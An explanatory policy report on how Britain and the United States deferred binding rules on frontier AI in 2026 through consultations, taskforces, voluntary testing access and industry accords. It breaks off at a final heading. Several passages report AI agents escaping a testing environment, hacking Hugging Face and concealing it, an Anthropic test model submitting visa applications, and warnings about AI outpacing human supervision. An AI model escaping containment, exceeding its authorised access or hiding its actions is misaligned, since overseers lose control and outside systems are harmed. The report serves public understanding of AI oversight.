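# Waiting for the review: how governments defer action on AI risk, and when waiting is justified

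## What does it mean to defer action until a review concludes?

Governments usually collect evidence before they write a new law, and in the meantime they often decline to say what the law will contain or whether there will be one. A government defers action when it states that it will decide on formal measures only after a review reports. A review is any official exercise that gathers evidence before a decision: a consultation, taskforce, rapid review, commission or inquiry. A formal measure is a binding law, regulation, order or licence condition. Ministers' speeches and agreements that companies can leave at any time are not formal measures.

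Frontier AI has become a common subject of such deferrals. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. Australian ministers describe them as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman. Under both definitions, the models covered change as the technology advances, so a rule for frontier AI has to fit models that nobody has built yet. Officials therefore have some reason to want evidence before they legislate, although that evidence also goes out of date.

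Two other kinds of delay resemble deferral. One is plain postponement, which involves no review. In August 2026, a reporter asked Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, about compulsory testing of models. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, he replied that if regulation came to seem useful, "of course, we will look at it". He didn't name a review that would settle the question or a date for settling it. The other is delaying the start of a law that the legislature has already passed, as the European Union did in 2026 with part of its AI Act. In that case the text is already public and only the start date changes.

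If nobody acts further, a law with a postponed start date still takes effect, whereas deferral and plain postponement both end in no rule. Deferral does at least let outsiders check whether the review has reported and how the government responded. With Washington's 120-day taskforce of 2026, they know which day to check. But if a review reports and no minister responds, the deferral can turn into a plain postponement without any announcement.

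### The steps, and where they stop

A deferral that runs its full course begins with an event such as an accident or a scandal. A minister makes a public statement. The government then writes terms of reference, which set out what the review must examine, by when and for whom. The reviewers gather evidence and write a report. The government responds, accepting some recommendations and declining others. If any accepted recommendation needs legal force, the government drafts a formal measure and takes it through whatever approval the constitution requires.

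The process can stop at nearly every one of these points. The best British evidence concerns public inquiries, which are official investigations set up by ministers and run by independent chairs. Much of it comes from *Public inquiries*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Some inquiries stall straight after the announcement. The health secretary announced one into a mental health trust in north-east England in December 2025, but by September 2026 it still had no chair and so could not begin its substantive work. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to get from announcement to opening session. The form can also change. An investigation of maternity care in Leeds was first promised as a public inquiry and became an independent review.

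Inquiries can run into problems while gathering evidence. Police investigations often delay an inquiry, because witnesses who might incriminate themselves cannot testify freely. Anyone the draft report criticises has a right to reply before publication, and lawyers can slow that process. The national inquiry into child sexual abuse was on its fourth chair by the end of 2017. Ministers can also end an inquiry outright, though none has ever done so.

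Governments can also delay action after a review has reported. Some inquiries have no obligation to recommend anything. Where a report does contain recommendations, they have no legal force of their own, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes of the 46 recommendations of an Australian parliamentary committee. It is easy to notice that an inquiry has no chair, but harder to complain about an unanswered report, because the government has by then held the review it promised.

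Even after Parliament passes an Act, new rules may not bind anyone until ministers make regulations under it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave British ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used these powers by October 2026.

### Kinds of review

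Reviews differ greatly in who runs them and what the reviewers can demand. The lengths below are typical, and the names vary between countries.

| Kind | Who runs it | Powers | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The department that would make the rule | None; people answer if they wish | Weeks to a few months |
| Taskforce | Officials or outside experts whom the government picks | Whatever its founding document grants, often none over companies | Months, though some become permanent |
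| Rapid review | The government's own officials | Access to official files; companies usually cooperate by choice | Weeks to a few months |
| Commission | Appointed members, usually from outside government | Depends on the country and the founding document | Often more than a year |
| Statutory inquiry | An independent chair whom a minister picks | Can compel testimony and documents | Often several years |

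British guidance sets no minimum length for consultations, only a "proportionate amount of time", according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Australia's rapid review, which followed an OpenAI agent's entry into a Medicare statistics portal, took about seven weeks from the prime minister's disclosure to published recommendations. Completed British inquiries launched since 1990 have taken much longer on average, at just over three years, though they ranged from 45 days to more than 13 years, according to the Institute for Government.

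Statutory inquiries have on average taken twice as long as non-statutory ones, which cannot compel witnesses or take evidence under oath. But an inquiry with a statutory basis need not be slow. New Zealand's statutory "government inquiries" take 10 months on average, according to the Institute for Government, partly because they deal with narrower and more immediate questions.

The length of a review matters more when its subject changes quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited government tests in which the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that pace held, the tasks would be about four times as long at the end of a 10-month inquiry as at the start, and roughly 150 times as long at the end of a three-year one. This calculation uses a single measure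 and is not a forecast, but it suggests why a form of review that suits a rail accident may suit frontier AI badly.

Parliamentary committees also hold inquiries, but these belong to the legislature and involve deferral only when a government says it is waiting for one.

### Six features to compare

Six features of a review are a better guide than its name to whether it will lead to a decision, because a government can call almost anything a taskforce.

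- A deadline is a date by which the review must report. British public inquiries have no set time frame, and their terms of reference often contain only an indicative one. A coroner whose inquest runs past a year, by contrast, has to explain why to the chief coroner.
- Clear terms of reference put questions whose answers would settle something. "Should developers have to report incidents within 72 hours?" is such a question, and "What are the opportunities and risks of AI?" is not. For a British statutory inquiry the minister sets the terms after consulting the chair and may later amend them in the public interest, as the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries* explain. So the government that is waiting for the answer also writes the question.
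- Independence concerns who picks the reviewers and who can dismiss them. It also concerns where the evidence comes from. Most of what anyone knows about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it, and reviewers without legal powers see what the company shows them.
- Publication means that the public gets the report itself, or at least its recommendations, at about the time ministers do.
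- A duty to respond obliges the government to answer by a certain date. The Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) ask departments to publish a response within 12 weeks of a consultation or explain why they cannot. The duty is a soft one: the department gave an earlier edition, the *2016 consultation principles* (2016), no legal force.
- Interim measures are limited and preferably reversible steps that a government takes while the review is still running. A temporary order to report serious incidents would be one, if it lapsed unless the legislature renewed it.

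Interim measures make waiting for the review less harmful, which may also weaken the pressure to finish it. Unlike the other five, they do not make the review itself better or faster.

### Why people expected rules in 2026

Demands for formal measures grew in 2026 because AI agents from several developers entered outside computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that works for hours or days on a task a person gives it, choosing its own steps. In the best-known case, which Rough describes, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed failures to contain their models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest. Dario Amodei,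 the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call; in November he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* recounts. Some officials distrusted the developers' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the American competition regulator, warned that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law could appear to be "moat digging", or shutting out rivals. In a September poll that the Associated Press cites in an article on WPXI, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

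### The AI Security Institute and voluntary access

Much of the evidence that governments say they are waiting for comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, often before their developers release them. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out safety research and to pass information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis. The paper also states that the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for decisions to release models and does not certify any system as safe. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

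In the sequence above, AISI belongs to the evidence step. Its founding paper described better understanding of the risks as the first step, which would then inform Britain's regulatory framework. Waiting for that understanding is an awkward reason to defer action, because there is always another model to test. When a commission reports and dissolves, people can ask what comes next, but a permanent institute keeps producing evidence, so a minister who wants more before deciding can always point to some on the way.

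AISI also depends on companies' consent, but this has worked fairly well. Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI is also well funded compared with its American counterpart, which has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

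In September 2026 AISI temporarily lost its voluntary access to new models, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them until American agencies had finished a review. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already kept the latest version of its Mythos model from the institute without giving a reason; Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by the company within a month. Washington then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but AISI had no legal means of ending it sooner. Voluntary access depends on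 the company agreeing and its own government not objecting.

A legal power would let an official demand a model and penalise a refusal. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and the company disagree about a model's safety. The last gap seems the most serious, because even with access, AISI could find a model dangerous and have no way to stop its release. The committee therefore wants a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit deployment.

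Legislation would not give Britain full control either. The committee acknowledged that most of the developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British statute would reach them mainly through their business in Britain. If one had been in force in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to weigh a British legal duty against a request from the White House. They might still have sided with the White House, but they would have faced a penalty for breaking British law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a tipping point in AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A company could turn the offer down without breaking any British law.

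## What happened to Britain's promised AI law?

Britain has no law on frontier AI, although Labour promised one before it came to power in July 2024. Its manifesto committed the party to "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but gave no date and did not specify what the companies would have to do. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the pledge and complains that no bill had followed. By early December 2026, almost two and a half years after the election, ministers had still not introduced one.

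### From the manifesto to the 2026 King's Speech

A British government sets out its planned laws in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of each parliamentary session. In the July 2024 speech, the new government promised only to seek appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

Ministers came closest to a plan in January 2025, when they replied to a report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. They agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). They also promised to establish AISI by Act of Parliament.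 The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so this step alone might not have let it require them to provide a model. The reply deferred legislation in the ordinary way, until after a consultation, but the consultation did not appear in 2025.

In February 2025 ministers delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. The bill was then expected to make companies give their models to AISI for testing. AISI had no power to require this when it lost access in September 2026. One senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals", but another source said that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas.

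In June 2025 the government delayed the bill again, to the next session, planning to broaden it and include copyright. No consultation was open, so January's deferral had become a simple postponement. In a December debate, an MP called the lack of an AI bill that session "profoundly disappointing" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

By then ministers were answering questions about the bill differently. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords, wrote that AI "is already regulated in the UK" under existing rules. That doesn't rule out wanting an AI law as well, but it is in tension with the view ten months earlier that AI-specific legislation was needed. In January 2026 an MP asked about the bill's progress and timetable, and what the government was doing in the meantime. Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation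 ahead of future parliamentary sessions" and pointed again to existing rules, whereas a year earlier ministers had said that a consultation was coming.

The next session opened in May 2026, again without a frontier AI bill. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister pointed instead to the "regulation for growth Bill", which was meant to make regulation drive growth, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The next King's Speech will not come before late 2027, according to a September commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. Governments can still introduce bills that were not in the King's Speech, and they regularly do so when something urgent comes up.

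### The Vallance taskforce

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. He merged the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy, into the business department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan, who had held the AI brief since September 2025, had declined in January to give a timetable. He kept the brief and began attending Cabinet.

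On 24 July the government launched the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan leads its work. Its remit is "to transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its "fundamental purpose" is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. Responsibility for AISI moved to the same central office. The launch announcement did not mention regulating developers.

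The taskforce therefore looks more like a delivery unit than a review. Ministers said it would learn from the Vaccines Taskforce, whose job was to obtain vaccines during the pandemic. That model can help a government act quickly once it knows what it wants, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to regulate an industry. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted at the time that the government had given few details of the remit. Further details emerged only piecemeal. On 23 September the taskforce gained a security adviser, Jade Leung, who was stepping back for personal reasons from full-time posts as the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

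By early December, the taskforce appeared to have no published terms of reference and no reporting deadline. Ministers had not promised to publish its findings. They could still cite its work as a reason to delay a decision on frontier AI, and nobody outside government could then tell whether it was running late.

### Regulation if voluntary testing falls short

In August, Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This resembles a conditional commitment, a public promise to take a stated measure if a stated event occurs. But Narayan didn't say how many refused models, or how serious an incident, would count as failure, and he said only that ministers would "consider" regulation, so they could respond in any way or not at all.

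Events tested the remark within weeks. In his written statement of 7 September, he described frontier agents as increasingly able to act on their own, and listed no frontier AI bill. In the Commons that month, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised Anthropic's refusal to give AISI its latest model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer", as quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. When Washington then asked two companies to hold back their models, ministers negotiated to recover access. They succeeded, which a defender of the voluntary system could fairly count in its favour, but their success also meant that they never had to say whether a company's refusal met Narayan's condition.

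At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan went further and argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people and might escape their control. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasons as being that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

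The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks an expensive civil lawsuit from the owners, but that isn't a ban. British copyright law also barely applies to training done abroad. In the best-known British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over Stability AI's training of an image generator because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain. The agents that caused alarm in 2026 came from American companies. Even if Narayan were right about what a developer may build in Britain, his argument would not affect models built in California and sold to British customers.

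### The statement of 12 October

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), an update to Parliament on 12 October, gave the fullest list of what ministers were doing in place of a frontier AI law. The table sorts these measures by how firm they were on that day.

| Measure | What Narayan told Parliament | Status on 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's access to unreleased models | Kept after talks with the companies and the American government; AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Done |
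| Pilots using frontier AI to find flaws in government software | Two pilots found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments | Done |
| Wider use of that programme across government | An "urgent extension" | Promised without a date |
| A government response to serious incidents caused by AI agents | Officials were "developing our plans" | Promised without a date |
| National Cyber Action Plan | "Upcoming" | Promised without a date |
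| New AI provisions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Ministers were "considering how the regime can be strengthened" | Under consideration |
| Ways to verify developers' claims | Ministers would "explore" how British hardware expertise could help | Under consideration |

No measure on the list came with a date. The cyber plan acquired one later, when Downing Street announced it for 9 December.

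The statement's wording on incident response was firmer at the top than further down. Narayan began by saying he was setting out action to "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents involving AI agents. The detailed passage said the government was taking "first steps" and would build on its plans "in the weeks and months ahead". Someone who read only the introduction would think a response team was being set up, when officials were still working out what one should do.

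The software pilots are the more solid of the two finished items, because the government owns the code and can keep fixing it whatever anyone else decides. AISI's access still depended on the companies' consent. Narayan told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. He was arguing for expertise inside government, but the same point supports legal powers equally well, and he did not propose any.

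Verification is the least developed item and may matter most. An agreement to limit or slow AI development would be worth little if nobody could check that the parties were keeping to it. Special hardware might help, for example by recording how much computing power a company had used to train a model. But a commitment to explore the subject does not require a budget, a deadline or any particular result.

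### The two bills before Parliament

Two bills in the 2026 session bear on the promise. The government's own, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tightens the security duties on essential services such as water, energy and health, and extends them to data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. Organisations would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours and would face higher fines for neglecting security, according to 10 Downing Street. The bill has moved slowly. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that ministers introduced it in the Commons in November 2025 and carried it over into the new session, where it resumed on 14 May 2026 at report stage, a late step in the Commons. Peers were preparing amendments for its committee stage in early September, according to papers on the UK Parliament website.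 At the end of November the government was still promising to pass it.

Once in force, the bill would be a formal measure, and its 24-hour duty would bind organisations that are mostly possible victims of an AI-enabled attack. A frontier developer would come under the rules if it ran a data centre in Britain, for example, but probably not because it had built a dangerous model. In October Narayan suggested additions that would cover AI more directly, including identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them. He said that ministers would discuss these with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators concerned while the bill was going through Parliament. Any additions to the bill would have to be made before it became an Act.

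After the hearing of 30 November, Downing Street announced an amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. If Parliament accepts it, ministers will have a legal duty to hold that review, which they do not have for any of their other promises to look at AI risk. However, the review would be about the state's own computer systems, and the announcement gave no date for it.

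The other bill, introduced by Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, and drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, is aimed directly at developers. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems, restrict work on their precursors, and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Ministers would also have to seek a global ban. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the relevant human authorities. This definition avoids an argument about how clever a machine must be, but a developer might not know that a system met it until the system had been built, which is presumably why the bill covers precursors.

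Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Burnham asking him to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

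The Commons listed the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Bills of this kind almost never become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time, and there was no sign that it had done so. By early December, the narrower measures hadn't appeared either, unless ministers meant the possible additions to the cyber bill.

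### The AISI letter and the hearing of 30 November

In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. On Monday 30 November Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair the specialist committees. He told them that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He then read out parts of a letter that AISI had sent him over the weekend and published that day.

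LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports AISI's central judgement that, if development continued as it was, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it, though AISI remained "highly uncertain". AISI's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI thought this had come "a lot closer in recent months" and found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

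The evidence behind the letter came partly from AISI's three years of research and partly from the developers. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, it reports, the average researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI also described a danger that does not require full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

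AISI itself cautioned that many of these figures are the developers' internal estimates, and that shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress. The letter warns of a trend but makes no firm prediction. Two of its points are still a problem for a government that wants more evidence before it acts. Companies increasingly use their best models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them, so officials may learn late what the models can do. Clear signs of recursive self-improvement may also become available only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico. A government that waits for proof of this danger could therefore get it too late to use it.

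Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair. He also set out four principles for an international agreement:

- People should be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
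- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20 to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit that Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish draft standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, the standards will be voluntary and will cover monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and managing risk.

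The hearing marked a real change in how seriously Downing Street took AI. Burnham admitted to MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. In July AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" concern of his, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), but now he was taking personal charge of it. The latest Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

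### Who is bound by any of this?

No AI developer took on a new legal duty on 30 November. The Cabinet committee can settle policy between ministers, who must then support it in public, but its decisions do not bind companies. The four principles are an agenda for negotiation. The second and third, on incident reporting and independent checks, would work as clauses in a British statute. Burnham instead proposed them for an international text and asked the companies to cooperate for now.

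The Manchester Compact would not bind developers either, even if every government signed it, because G20 leaders' agreements are political commitments. Each country would need domestic law or licence conditions to enforce it against a company. The G20 also works by consensus, so the text would need American support. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV's report on the hearing. A compact that satisfied him might contain little about obligations. Britain could still benefit if the compact made similar national laws easier to pass elsewhere, since a rule shared by several large markets is harder for a developer to avoid than one that applies only in Britain.

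The reviews ordered or proposed that week were about cyber defence. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the attack, asked the affected department for an expert-led review of the lessons, and asked the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid review of every department's defences. The cyber bill amendment would add another review. Downing Street gave no reporting date for any of them, and none is meant to decide whether frontier developers should face binding rules. The January 2025 consultation would have sought views on that question, and ministers have announced no replacement.

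King Charles was to hold a session on AI principles at the palace on Friday 4 December, and the National Cyber Action Plan was to follow on 9 December. The plan's stated purpose is to protect businesses and the public from attacks, so it again concerns defence more than developers' conduct. On the day of the hearing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reports. No British rule required the delay or would stop Anthropic from ending it early.

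Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to start responding, according to UA.News. By early December, the government had not said which binding British measure, if any, would come before then.

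## What has Washington put off, and until when?

The White House put off decisions about frontier AI twice in 2026. In May, President Trump postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it, and he signed a slightly weaker version twelve days later. He and six companies then signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials with 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them. None of the three requires developers to do anything.

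### The order that Trump postponed in May

Most of the order told federal agencies to defend their own computer systems. The contentious part would have given the government early access to the most capable models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the process from a leaked draft. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying and codes, would decide using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The partners could then find and fix weaknesses before the public got the model.

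Under the draft, the government could have had access to the model up to 90 days before the partners did, but only if the developer agreed. Agencies would have had to build this process, but companies would not have had to use it. The draft also included a clause ruling out mandatory licensing or approval.

The White House called off the signing ceremony on 21 May, about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to hinder America's lead over China. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licence requirement in practice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved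 AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who had pressed the president overnight. These accounts rely partly on unnamed officials, so it is hard to say whose appeal mattered most. The industry's worry had some basis, since some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before they are sold.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The new text cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 (some industry officials had wanted 14) and added the commerce secretary to the consultations. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found no other notable difference, and one of the firm's directors called the result "practically the same document".

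The shorter window may have made the scheme more workable. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the government had enough testers, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. A 90-day window might have left testers with all six at once, whereas a 30-day window would leave them with about two at a time, but less time for each.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the signed order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). Trump had repealed many of Joe Biden's AI safeguards when he returned to office in January 2025.

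The May delay was short, and it was a plain postponement because Trump did not order a review to settle his objections. The text he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets a more lasting limit by keeping the clause against compulsory licensing. Agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the voluntary framework. Federal agencies were reviewing unreleased models by September, when the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold such models from AISI, but it is unclear whether those reviews were part of this framework. Because the tests are classified, it is also hard for outsiders to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

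### What the companies signed in September

On 29 September, executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a term for the superhuman systems that Alex Sobel's bill would ban in Britain.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promises. Each company will:

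- monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological threats;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the rest and seeing that faults are fixed.

These are sensible things for a developer to do, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It is therefore not a formal measure, and a company that abandoned it would break no law. The accord also leaves much to the companies it is meant to check. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

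The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might bring a case against a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord. But the offence would be the false claim, and a company that admitted having no auditor would not face such a case.

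The signatories accepted that governments might one day have good reason to turn these promises into law. But the accord specifies no trigger for a law and no date for considering one, so it falls well short of a conditional commitment.

On 3 December the Force's members met the companies and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year. This is easy to check, but a company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, even if no audit has been done. The board committees are to review compliance by 31 January 2027, but the companies promised only to "aim" for this.

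### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force, and what it can do

Trump announced the Force on Sunday 4 October. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026), its first stated purpose was to keep America ahead in AI and its second was to protect Americans' interests. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. Three vice-chairs each have a committee: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on incident reporting and response; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, on critical infrastructure; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, on law enforcement.

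The vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary are also members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The White House released few details at the launch, and most of what is publicly known about the charter comes from press reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. Its report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. A much more specific question is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

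The charter apparently gives the Force no new powers over companies. According to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force can recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing authority, while industry remains the main manager of the risks. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

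After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders used their first warning to developers to say that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning is a little odd because the Force is still supposed to be studying whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government at all. Michael is meanwhile designing a channel for early warnings. It could work as an interim measure because officials could start using it before the final report, but companies would report through it voluntarily unless another law required them to.

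At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that Sacks co-chairs. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last topic comes closest to the worry in AISI's November letter that people might lose the ability to supervise AI. Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It appears to have no separate deadline. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

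### When do the 120 days end?

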